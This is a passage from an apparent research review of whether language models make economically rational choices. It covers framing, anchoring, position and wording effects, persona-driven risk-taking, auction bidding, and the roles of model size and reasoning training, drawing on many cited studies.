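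The comparison with people is less reliable. Among 198 students, the gap was 19 points in decisions made after opening at most one card, smaller than any model's gap without cards. But the students saw each topic in only one wording and always saw the gain scenarios first, so their gap mixes the effect of wording with the effects of topic and fatigue.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between gambles. Switching between gain and loss versions of the gambles affected conversational models more than people, and hardly affected reasoning models. Chandramouli and Gernand tested no reasoning models, so the large gaps they found don't contradict the result for reasoning models.

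*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) reports a third result, which is harder to reconcile with the other two. Framing shifted the answers of all seven models tested in the opposite direction from people's. The models were given 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases, and each scenario had a neutral version and one designed to trigger the bias. The score is the difference between a model's answers to the two versions, as a share of the answer scale, and it is positive if the model shifts in the human direction. The average score for framing was −0.336.

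Both studies tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Framing barely affected these models in Ge and colleagues' experiment but shifted their choices in the opposite direction from people's in Kraishan's, so the difference must come largely from the tests. Ge and colleagues' score counts a model as consistent if it reverses its choice in the loss version, which suggests that they turned gains into losses of the same size rather than describing one outcome in two ways. Kraishan's result rests on only five scenarios.

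Wording can also have large effects on choices that don't involve money. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models to vote in a life-or-death dilemma. Option A was always safe, while option B was safe only if enough others chose it too. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with one wording and 68.8% with another. Wang and Zhang treat the two wordings as logically equivalent, but only the first stated that anyone who chose A would survive. That omission in the second wording may explain part of the difference.

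### Anchoring, ownership and impatience

Anchoring means that an estimate drifts towards a number mentioned beforehand, even an irrelevant one. Of the six biases Kraishan tested, it was the only one that ran in the same direction as in humans, and it did so in every model. The average shift was 16.3% of the scale, or about one and a half steps on an 11-point scale. Asking the models to repeat the numbers in the prompt before answering reduced the shift by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

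Other tests found anchoring in the same direction, but the size of the effect varied. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reports mostly positive effects in six open models, with large differences between them, and used alternative questions to make memorised answers less likely. According to research summarised in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), models can resist an anchor when they are confident but wrong, and can be swayed by one when they are unconfident, even if their original answer was accurate. Anchoring is a weakness in a business agent because anyone negotiating with it can name a number first.

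There is less evidence on how ownership affects models' choices. People often demand more money to give up something they own than they would pay to get it (the endowment effect). Tak and colleagues found the reverse in their reasoning-model experiments. This reversal would be more dangerous for a shop than the human bias. A person who values a mug at $5 when buying and $8 when selling makes too few trades. If an agent would buy the mug for $8 and sell it for $5, customers could repeatedly sell it the mug and buy it back, and the agent would lose $3 each time.

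Researchers measure impatience by offering a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. A common formula values a sum x after a delay d at x / (1 + kd), where a higher k means more impatience. If k is 0.05 a month, $1,000 in a year is worth $1,000 / 1.6 = $625 today. Ross and colleagues gave models a choice between up to $1,000 immediately and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. Three models passed a basic check, and all three were more impatient than people. Four of the others failed because they preferred $0 now to some positive amount later.

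It is unclear whether current models are still so impatient. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) also describe models as more impatient than people in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, but they are summarizing earlier work. Tak and colleagues report that the reasoning models they tested took only limited account of money losing value over time, which suggests something closer to patience. The formula may be part of the problem. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) points out that curves developed for people may not best describe a model's choices.

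### Where the biases might come from

Models are trained on text that people wrote, so they may have picked up human biases. They may also have picked up descriptions of those biases, including research papers that call them mistakes. A model might also match a question to a famous experiment in its training text and repeat the usual answer.

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a chatbot chose between 20 cents in four weeks and slightly smaller sums sooner. Asked to explain its choices, the chatbot identified the questions as a classic test of impatience. It said that a rational actor with no time preference would always wait, and that it had estimated where a typical person would switch. This shows that the chatbot could identify the experiment, but a model's account of its own reasoning isn't reliable evidence of how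 it reached its answers.

In Chandramouli and Gernand's study, once GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could open cards, most of their remaining framing effect came from one scenario, an outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". GPT-4.1 chose the safe option there in 73% of runs and GPT-4o in 66%, compared with at least 96.7% in every other scenario. That scenario closely resembles Tversky and Kahneman's and is also the only one that mentions deaths. Either could explain the result, and the study did not separate the two.

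Yechiam and Tarabeih tested directly whether models copy human preferences, in four studies of GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 with 100 separate sessions per model and condition. They began with two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, so that the models could not have seen the choice in a famous experiment. They told the models that the currencies were worth exactly the same, but that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a lottery paying 10 units of either currency and a sure amount of one of them. When the sure amount was also 10 units, the models followed the human preference in 37.5% of sessions, taking the sure amount only if it came in the popular currency. When it was 5 units, they still did so in 17% of sessions, even though taking the sure amount halved the expected value.

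This isn't necessarily irrational, since a popular currency might be easier to spend. In their second study, Yechiam and Tarabeih therefore reversed the numbers, so that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as would anyone who values the two currencies equally. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o inferred in every session that people preferred Tenits. But the prompt encouraged this inference by stating that people "tend to treat them differently" just before giving the examples.

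The third study used the coin tosses in the table above. The models read about an invented experiment in which people were either loss averse or the opposite, gain seeking.

| Average λ | After reading about loss-averse people | After reading about gain-seeking people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.22 to 1.26 | 1.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.74 | 0.93 to 0.94 |

It made almost no difference whether the experiment had 10,583 participants or 43. Qwen seems to have copied the majority's choices directly. In the loss-averse version, half the people accepted the $3 toss and most rejected the $4 one. Someone who accepts the $3 toss but rejects the $4 one has a λ of (6/4 + 6/3) / 2 = 1.75, almost exactly Qwen's average.

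In the fourth study, Yechiam and Tarabeih had the models read the abstract of a meta-analysis on loss aversion before facing the tosses. They used three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments and put people's average λ at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. (Yechiam co-wrote the last one. The range also reflects disagreement among researchers about whether people are loss averse at all.) The models' own λ was higher when the abstract reported a higher one. GPT-4o's average was 1.79 after the abstract reporting 1.96, and 1.04 after the one reporting 1.07. Qwen's averages differed much less, at 1.17 and 1.05. When GPT-4o read the full papers, its averages were 1.52 and 1.08.

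Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiment supports the claim that text in the prompt can change a model's attitude to losses, which is narrower than their conclusion that papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies. They told the models to answer using only the information provided, so a model given only a paper about loss-averse people could reasonably comply by answering as those people would. Without any paper, GPT-4o's λ was 1.09, about what a chooser guided only by expected value would score by declining the $6 toss. GPT-4o's training data presumably included a lot of writing about loss aversion, but it had hardly any effect on these choices.

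Both models date from 2024, and newer models may show a larger or smaller effect. The effect was also easy to reduce in GPT-4o. When it answered all six tosses together, reading about loss-averse people changed its choices only at $6, where both answers have the same expected value.

Copying people also can't explain biases that people don't have. Kraishan found that models shifted, on average, in the opposite direction from people on framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment (continuing to invest in a failing project) and confirmation bias. With five scenarios for each bias, only the framing result was statistically reliable. Kraishan suggests that training models to give rational-sounding answers may have overcorrected for these biases. However, Marks and Vollberg found that even a version of Llama 3.1 without such training exaggerated gains. They suggest that the cause may be the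 language itself, because positive emotion words are more common than negative ones.

### Is "human-like" the right description?

A model can make the same choice as a person for different reasons, so a few shared biases don't show that it weighs risks as people do. Ge and colleagues correlated each model's choices with those of their 360 human participants across all versions of the gambles. Among leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation, at 0.42.

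A good fit to prospect theory doesn't establish that a model shares human biases either. The theory described the choices of eight of Marks and Vollberg's nine models better than the alternatives did, but it includes expected value as a special case. Human biases show up in its parameter values, such as a loss-aversion parameter (λ) of around 2, which none of the models had. The theory can also leave much of a model's behavior unexplained. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026), the best-fitting variant had an average R² of 0.51, where 1 is a perfect fit.

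In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) ran a stricter test that checked the steps supposedly leading to a choice. They used a theory in which people first decide what kind of problem they face. For example, jam seems like a luxury in a farm shop, so buyers focus more on quality and less on price than they would in a convenience store, where it seems like a staple. The researchers asked 12 models to choose between a standard and a premium version of each of 100 products. They added cues that the purchase was, for example, a special treat or an ordinary one, and varied price and quality separately to measure how much each mattered.

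The models' choices resembled people's. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to pick the premium version after a luxury cue as after a practical one. When a question had no cue but followed eight example purchases, changing all eight from practical to luxury also raised premium choices, from 49% to 74%.

The predicted change in attention, with less sensitivity to price and more to quality, appeared in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue. By chance, 25% would show it if each sensitivity were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the other. A higher price still made the models less likely to pick the premium version, and higher quality made them more likely to, so their choices were not random. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models make human-looking choices in a different way from people, but they took the human pattern from earlier research and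 did not give people the same questions.

Some of these shifts may not be biases. A customer who mentions a special treat gives the model a good reason to pick the better product. Paying with a gift card is a clearer test of bias, because the buyer in the prompt would keep any unspent balance, just as with money from a bank account. The gift card still raised premium choices by 36%.

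## Do a model's choices change when only the wording, role or format changes?

A consistency test such as GARP uses the same wording for every budget, so a model can pass it and still choose differently when the wording changes. Rational choice also requires invariance, which means that a choice between two things should stay the same if they swap places in a list, if their labels change, or if a third option is added that is worse than both. Reusens and colleagues cite a definition of rational agents with four axioms, one of which is invariance to irrelevant context, and they add that models are easier to nudge than people.

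In the results described earlier, GPT-3.5 became much less consistent when Chen and colleagues restated the prices, and gain or loss wording influenced the choices of many conversational models. But those results don't show how strong the effect of a description is compared with the model's preferences. A weak effect changes the choice only when the model values two options almost equally, but a strong one can lead it to choose an option it otherwise values clearly less.

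### Reading preferences from token scores

Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster measured both in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. In June 2026 they had twelve models choose between investment portfolios. Option A might offer an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and option B an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The standard deviation measures how far returns typically stray from the expected return. The model had to answer with a single letter.

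A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. At the standard temperature, the odds of token A against token B are e raised to the power of A's score minus B's. A gap of 0 gives odds of 50:50, a gap of 1 gives 73:27 and a gap of 3 gives 95:5.

Buchanan and Foster prove that the same formula describes a chooser who has a fixed utility for each option, adds a random error to each and takes the highest total. Economists have used this model of choice since the 1970s, but they have to estimate people's utilities from many choices. The researchers could read the scores directly for the seven open models in the study, whose weights anyone can download. They treated each score as a utility and the gap between scores as the strength of preference. They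 could not see the scores of the five commercial models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so they mostly asked each question 20 to 50 times and counted the answers.

Testing whether a model's scores are consistent requires comparing scores from separate questions, because any set of scores within one question produces a consistent ranking.

| Test | Requirement | Scores of the twelve models |
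|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Monotonicity | Prefer a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually turns into a better one | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Never prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Give two identical portfolios the same probability | 0.000 to 0.836 |
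| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the odds between two portfolios the same when a third, worse than both, joins them | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models did very well on the tests about money. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest transitivity score, with cycles in a seventh of the chains that could produce one, and every other model scored at least 0.957. These scores are slightly too favorable, because for monotonicity, continuity and transitivity the researchers showed each pair in both orders and cancelled out the effect of position before scoring, while an agent running a shop usually sees a list once, in one order.

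The models failed the tests about presentation. Nine of the twelve scored below 0.1 on reflexivity. A score that low corresponds to giving one letter more than 95% of the probability even though both letters stood for the same portfolio. On independence, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change in the odds. A change of that size against X would reverse a 60:40 preference for X, making it 33:67, but would only reduce a 90:10 preference to 75:25.

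### How a near-tie reverses

The position bias also affects choices between different portfolios, as an appendix to Buchanan and Foster's paper shows. They gave the seven open models pairs of different portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times, which means the order decided the result. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of pairs where a higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% of pairs they had matched to be about equally attractive. Buchanan and Foster's argument that the bias has no economic consequence therefore applies only to identical portfolios, where it doesn't matter which one a model picks.

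The fitted numbers for Qwen 3 14B show why. Buchanan and Foster write the utility of a portfolio as μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. Qwen's fitted β is 0.0033. Suppose portfolio X has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, while portfolio Y has an expected return of 13% and a standard deviation of 35%.

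- Utility of X: 10 − 0.0033 × (900 + 100) = 6.7
- Utility of Y: 13 − 0.0033 × (1,225 + 169) = 8.4

Each unit of utility moves the model's score gap by 0.63, so Y's 1.7-unit advantage gives it a lead of 1.7 × 0.63 = 1.07. But being listed first adds 1.38 on average to an option's score, whichever option it is.

| | Y comes first | X comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Y's lead in the scores | 1.07 + 1.38 = 2.45 | 1.07 − 1.38 = −0.31 |
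| Probability of choosing Y | 92% | 42% |

If Y returned 16% instead, it would lead by 2.78 before any bonus, and the model would choose it 98% of the time when it came first and 80% of the time when it came second.

The same numbers can be used to convert the position bonus into return. For Qwen 3 14B, coming first is worth 1.38 / 0.63, or about 2.2 percentage points of risk-adjusted return. Llama 3.1 8B had the best reflexivity score of all twelve models and a position bonus of only 0.17, but its preferences are so weak that coming first is worth about 4.5 points. Gemma 4 scored zero on reflexivity, but its preferences are strong, so coming first is worth only about 0.4 points, and the order decided just 4% of its trade-offs between return and risk. The reflexivity score is therefore a poor guide to how much money a position bias would cost. These figures are averages, though, and the bonus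 varies with the portfolios on offer. For Qwen 3 8B, it favoured the second option when the researchers drew the pairs at random.

Asking models to reason aloud did not reduce the effect of option order. Buchanan and Foster told four small open models, none of them reasoning models, to explain themselves before choosing, and the bonus for coming first grew in three of them. For Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.17 to 2.63. That model's preferences also became stronger, but by less, so coming first was now worth about 14 points. In the fourth model, Qwen 3 8B, a small bonus for the first option turned into a larger one for the second.

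### Risk aversion and the layout of the question

All twelve models were risk averse, with β between 0.003 and 0.011. If the standard deviation of a portfolio returning 5% doubled from 10% to 20%, the least risk-averse model would need a return of about 6% to compensate, and the most risk-averse about 9%. Two owners who give the same vague instruction to different models could therefore end up with quite different investments.

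The researchers also tried two other versions of the question on the open models. One put each portfolio's figures in a compact list, and the other changed a few words, such as "choose" to "select".

| β × 1,000 | Original wording | Compact list | Changed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
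| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 11.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

Gemma 4's choices hardly changed. Ministral went from the most risk-averse model in the study to an average one, and the compact list made Llama 3.1 8B almost indifferent to risk. The wording changed these two models' choices at least as much as the other models differed from one another, so it is hard to say that either has a particular attitude to risk.

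An owner can also set the attitude deliberately by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. Buchanan and Foster chose two values of β for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.0001 and 0.0045. For each training pair they calculated the score gap that a chooser with that β would have, then adjusted the weights to bring the model's own gap closer to it. On new portfolios, the two resulting models had a β of 0.000087 and 0.00456. (The paper says that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals. By its own standard errors neither does, but the misses are too small to matter.)

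A first version of this training met both targets but made the models more sensitive to irrelevant options, lowering their independence scores from 0.92 to 0.36 and 0.59. Buchanan and Foster then added penalties for reacting to position and to inferior options, which raised the scores to 0.95 and 0.80. So giving a model the right goal did not make it ignore irrelevant features of a question, which required separate training. They report results on the reworded questions only for the original models, so it is unclear whether the trained attitude would persist if the layout changed.

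A question can also change format by asking for a price instead of a choice. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* allows for the possibility that disagreements between a model's choices and prices are just noise. If a model chooses the safer gamble in 80% of runs but prices it higher in only 35%, at least 45% of the choice-price pairs must disagree, however the runs are matched. If a model reliably chooses the safer gamble but prices the riskier one higher, a trader could use it as a money pump by selling it the riskier gamble, swapping that for the safer one and buying the safer one back for less.

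### When a role should matter

The effect of a role is harder to judge than that of a reordered list, because a role can carry information about what somebody wants. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro chose hotel rooms for a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, and it took the cheapest room every time. It correctly followed the new goal, though perhaps too literally, since even a thrifty student would probably pay a cent more for a much better room. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) treats a failure to adapt as the error, and scores models on whether the risks they take suit the person described.

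A model's preferences can change with its role. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found that a model's task preferences in an "evil" role correlated slightly negatively with its preferences as an ordinary assistant. This supports Andrews's advice to test for consistency only within one role.

The largest role effect on risk-taking comes from a gambling experiment in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026). GPT-4.1 played a simulated slot machine for up to 50 rounds. In each round it could bet or stop, and a win paid double the bet. The model took the role of a rich, middle-income or poor person, with 150 sessions for each role.

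| Role | Starting balance | Goal in the prompt | Average rounds | Average bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | Preserve wealth, avoid unnecessary risk | 1.1 | $9.64 |
| Middle-income | $500 | Grow steadily, manage risk | 7.8 | $22.48 |
| Poor | $50 | Take calculated risks to improve finances | 37.4 | $6.74 |

Dubedy attributes this to prospect theory, arguing that a poor person feels behind and gambles to catch up, while a rich person has no reason to. The instructions are a simpler explanation, since the prompt told one character to avoid risk and another to take it (third column). Dubedy replies that nobody told the poor character to play 34 times as long as the rich one. That is true, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of wealth from the effect of instructions, because the two always changed together. Testing each goal with each balance would have separated them.

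The instructions don't justify all of GPT-4.1's bets, because taking a calculated risk still requires estimating the odds. One of the three machines paid out only 35% of the time, so a $10 bet on it lost $3 on average. Playing a few rounds to test it was reasonable, since the odds were unknown at first. But GPT-4.1 labeled that machine as probably biased in only 2% of rounds, and its estimate of the risk barely changed during a session.

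A role also doesn't excuse inconsistent choices, because an expert with unusual goals can still satisfy GARP. Wen's very low scores for expert roles would therefore be serious if they held up. Andrews cites them as evidence that such roles greatly reduce consistency, but this evidence is weak, because Wen's figures are in doubt and Wang and colleagues found no significant persona effect in their tests. Expert roles also made little difference to models' accuracy on hard questions, even when the expertise matched the subject, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. The role of a toddler had a larger effect, lowering accuracy in four of six models.

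Even telling a model to act rationally has only a modest effect. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), Bini, Cong and colleagues told twelve models to act as rational investors, and the share of rational answers to questions based on prospect theory rose by about 4 percentage points.

### Auctions, where the goal hardly matters

Some problems have the same best answer for nearly everyone, so if a role or a rewording changes a model's answer, the change must be an improvement or an error. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) used two such problems, one of which is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

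The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. Suppose that is $30. If you bid $25 and the highest rival bid is $20, you pay $20, just as you would have after bidding $30. If the highest rival bid is $27, you lose an item you could have bought at a profit of $3. Bidding too low therefore never lowers the price you pay. If you bid $35 and the highest rival bid is $33, you win but pay $3 more than the item is worth to you. Bidding your true value is best whatever your attitude to risk or your beliefs about the other bidders.

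Zhu and colleagues ran the auction with three bidders whose values ranged from $0 to $49. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, choosing older models because they still made enough mistakes to study. In the other problem, four students rank four schools, and a procedure called deferred acceptance makes it safe for them to rank honestly. The researchers then added text to the prompt without changing the rules.

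| Added text | Average bid minus value | School pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$2.67 | 4.2% |
| The possible outcomes, laid out as a tree | −$1.13 | 1.7% |
| Why honesty is safe | −$1.53 | 0.2% |
| What do you expect the others to do? | −$3.04 | 5.1% |
| You are risk averse | −$4.71 | about 19% |

Explaining the payoffs helped in both problems. In the auction, for example, the researchers told the model that its bid determined whether it won, not what it paid. The explanations' effect on the size of bidding errors was statistically significant when the researchers tested it alone, but narrowly missed significance after they corrected for having tried twenty different prompts. Describing the auction in terms of gains or losses did not reliably help. The average bid was $2.51 below value with gain wording and $3.44 below with loss wording, and neither wording significantly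 changed the average size of the errors. Gain and loss wording mostly made the school rankings worse.

The model bid less when the prompt gave it a risk-averse role. This was a plain mistake, because caution is no reason to bid less in this auction. With the opposite role, Claude 3.5 Haiku bid $8.40 too much on average.

Changing the format also helped. Zhu and colleagues replaced the sealed bid with a price that rose in steps, and at each step the model only had to decide whether to stay or leave. The best strategy is still to leave when the price reaches one's own value, but the average shortfall shrank to about $0.50.

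A model's choices should change when the rules change in a way that matters. In an ordinary auction, where the winner pays their own bid, bidding below value is the only way to make a profit. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, it is a mistake. GPT-4o planned to bid below value in 66% of ordinary auctions and 68% of second-price ones, apparently using the same approach in both.

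Newer models did much better, but one rewording still misled some of them. Under the standard description, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were off by only 3 cents on average. Zhu and colleagues then restated the same payment rule, arguably more clearly for a human reader, by telling the model that its "price to win" was the highest bid placed by any other player. The GPT-5 models did not react, but Claude Sonnet 5 went from perfect bids to an average error of $8.70. Many of its plans solved the wrong problem, correctly deriving the best strategy for an ordinary auction, where the winner pays their own bid. With three bidders, that strategy is to bid two-thirds of one's value. Following it every time would produce an average error of about $8.20, close to the observed one.

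### What this could do to a business agent

A business agent rarely faces the same decision twice in the same words. Each day it receives new emails, search results in a different order and a different selection of old notes. If these differences affect its choices, it may make a different decision even though nothing relevant has changed.

Most of these reversals would cost little, because they happen between options of nearly equal value. They get expensive if the agent pays to switch, for example a set-up fee each week for a new supplier. Listing suppliers in a fixed order may be worse than varying it, because errors partly cancel out when the order is random, but the same supplier benefits every day if a tool always sorts the list alphabetically. Suppliers might also learn which position or wording gets them chosen and use it. Shifts in risk attitude could cost more, since they affect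 more than near-ties. If its behaviour with portfolios carries over to inventory, an agent as sensitive to layout as Llama 3.1 8B might keep a large reserve of stock when the weekly report is written in sentences and almost none when it is a list.

Nobody appears to have measured these effects when a model runs a business. Buchanan and Foster sent each question in a fresh session, Dubedy kept the role fixed throughout each session, and Zhu and colleagues leave longer interactions to future work. Simulated businesses that can replay the same shocks would make the test fairly easy. Researchers could run an agent through the same weeks many times, shuffle the lists and reword the reports in half of the runs, and compare the profits. They would need the unchanged runs to measure how much profits vary without those changes.

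## Do larger models and models trained to reason choose more rationally?

Wang and colleagues found that listing the options made small models less consistent, but not large ones. Wording choices as gains or losses swayed conversational models but hardly affected reasoning models. Models improved in three ways over the same few years, so it would be too simple to conclude that irrational choices disappear as models get better.

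Models got larger, meaning that they have more parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. (Llama 7B has seven billion of them.) Developers also began training models to reason, mostly on problems in mathematics and programming. And models now write more text before they answer. An owner can often change this last thing without changing the model, by asking for an explanation or switching a reasoning mode on or off. Few comparisons between models isolate one of the three:

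| Comparison | Size | Training | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B and Llama 65B | Different | Similar | Similar |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct and Qwen3-30B Thinking | Same | Different | Different |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning off and on | Same | Same | Different |
| GPT-4o and o1-preview | Unpublished | Different | Different |

### Size

STEER, the 2024 test of optimality, gives the clearest early evidence on size. Raman and colleagues had written questions for 49 of its 64 elements of rationality, ranging from arithmetic to game theory, and gave them to 14 models. These are the shares of correct answers within three families of open models:

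| | 7B | 13B | 40B to 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 14% | 21% | 40% |
| Llama 2 | 9% | 16% | 42% |
| Falcon | 21% | not tested | 35% |

GPT-4 Turbo, the best model, got 64%. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters did not reliably beat random guessing.

Larger models clearly did better, but some of the gap probably has little to do with judgement. Llama 2 7B did worse than it would have by picking letters at random, so it must also have been failing in some other way. It may often have replied with something other than one of the letters offered. Raman and colleagues describe this problem in their next study, where they counted only the valid letters.

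GPT-4 Turbo wrote the test's questions from the researchers' templates, which may have helped it to answer them. Where the right answer depends on attitude to risk, the test treats indifference to risk as correct, so some cautious but consistent choices count as mistakes.

Even GPT-4 Turbo did no better than guessing on the harder levels. Many questions at those levels were game theory problems, such as choosing the best reply to an opponent's known move.

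*Rationality Check!* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found a strong correlation between size and rationality, in 20 models from 2022 to 2024. This is weaker evidence than the comparison within families, because the larger models were often newer too, and the sizes of the largest are estimates, since their developers don't publish them. The paper also defines rationality very broadly, including questionnaires on which a model rates its own self-reflection and its enjoyment of hard thinking. In the game theory part, the only model to score above people was Google's text-bison, with an estimated 340 billion parameters. GPT-4, with an estimated 1.8 trillion, scored below them.

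The pattern with model size was less regular on harder economic problems. *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on microeconomics questions about what consumers should buy, how much firms should produce and how markets set prices. Most large models did badly on at least some tasks. The exception was o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, which was the most accurate on all 13 tasks it was given. It did well even on profit maximisation, where every other model scored close to chance.

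The larger models' mistakes were also harder to spot. In one task, models had to find the cheapest way to reach a given level of satisfaction. In 51% of its wrong answers, GPT-4o instead solved a more familiar textbook problem, finding the most satisfaction a given budget can buy. The figure was 23% for the smaller GPT-4o mini, 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. Someone who can't check the derivation could easily accept an answer to the wrong problem.

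Some of the right answers depended on the multiple-choice format. In the profit questions, every correct answer by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Raman and colleagues checked came from trying the four listed options and keeping the most profitable one. When the researchers hid the options until the model had finished its reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 33% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When models had to write the answer themselves, none got more than 10% right, though the researchers did not give o1-preview this version. Trying every option is a sensible method, but it requires somebody to supply a short list that contains the best one.

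### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

The tests above have correct answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, instead tested whether a model's preferences about the state of the world are consistent with each other, as GARP tests for choices within a budget. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer.

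Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the researchers fitted a utility function with noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is worth 1 unit more on average and both variances are 0.5, the fraction equals 1 and the model should choose x 84% of the time. If one set of numbers predicts most of the choices, the preferences are close to coherent.

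The fit improved with scale. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles in the preferences among three outcomes. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%. They plotted the rate against scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so the trend reflects capability as much as size.

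They conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". The low rate of cycles is good evidence that large models rank outcomes consistently, but there are several reasons to doubt the broader claim about value systems.

- Mazeika and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and pooled the answers. A model that always answered "A" would therefore look indifferent rather than inconsistent. Buchanan and Foster's models rarely produced cycles either, yet most of them strongly favoured one of two identical portfolios because of its position.
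- A simple rule is enough to avoid cycles. A model could rank outcomes by how pleasant they sound, for example.
- These are stated preferences about imaginary events. Nothing happened as a result of the answers, and the model had nothing to give up.
- A model's preferences depend on its role, as Gilg and colleagues found, so a ranking belongs to the model together with its prompt.

### Training to reason

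The best evidence on reasoning models and risk comes from *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, the comparison of 20 models with 360 people mentioned earlier. Ge and colleagues built the whole experiment from three pairs of gambles:

| Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 and 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

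Each pair also had a version with losses. Some questions described the gambles outright, as in the table. Others showed only a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option, so the model had to work out how good the options were. The researchers also swapped the order of the options and varied whether they asked for an explanation. This gave 324 questions per model, each asked ten times.

Ge and colleagues then correlated each model's choices with those of an imaginary chooser who always takes the option with the higher expected value. The correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and below 0.5 for the leading conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). For people it was only 0.14, but the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value.

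A rational chooser can still have a low correlation. The square-root investor from the first section is perfectly consistent, but would choose option B in all three rows of the table, disagreeing with expected value in two of them. The conversational models' low correlations seem to have a different cause. When the researchers fitted a version of prospect theory to the choices, most of these models had about the same attitude to risk as the reasoning models, but they were much less reliable at picking the option they seemed to value more, and they often switched when the order or the wording changed.

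The gap between the groups was larger when models saw payoff histories instead of descriptions. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose almost as well from histories, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat worse. The conversational models' choices moved far from expected value and became more like people's, although people's own choices moved closer to expected value. Smaller open reasoning models also got much worse in most cases, so training to reason did not always prevent this decline. Many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20, so the length of the text was probably not the problem.

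To find the cause, Ge and colleagues compared conversational and reasoning versions of open models, matched by size. The numbers below come from the fitted theory and measure how reliably a model picks the option it values more when the gambles are described explicitly. A score of zero means the model chooses at random, and the researchers capped the scale at 1,000.

| | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
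| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 57 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 56 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 215 | 121 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 1,000 | 1,000 |

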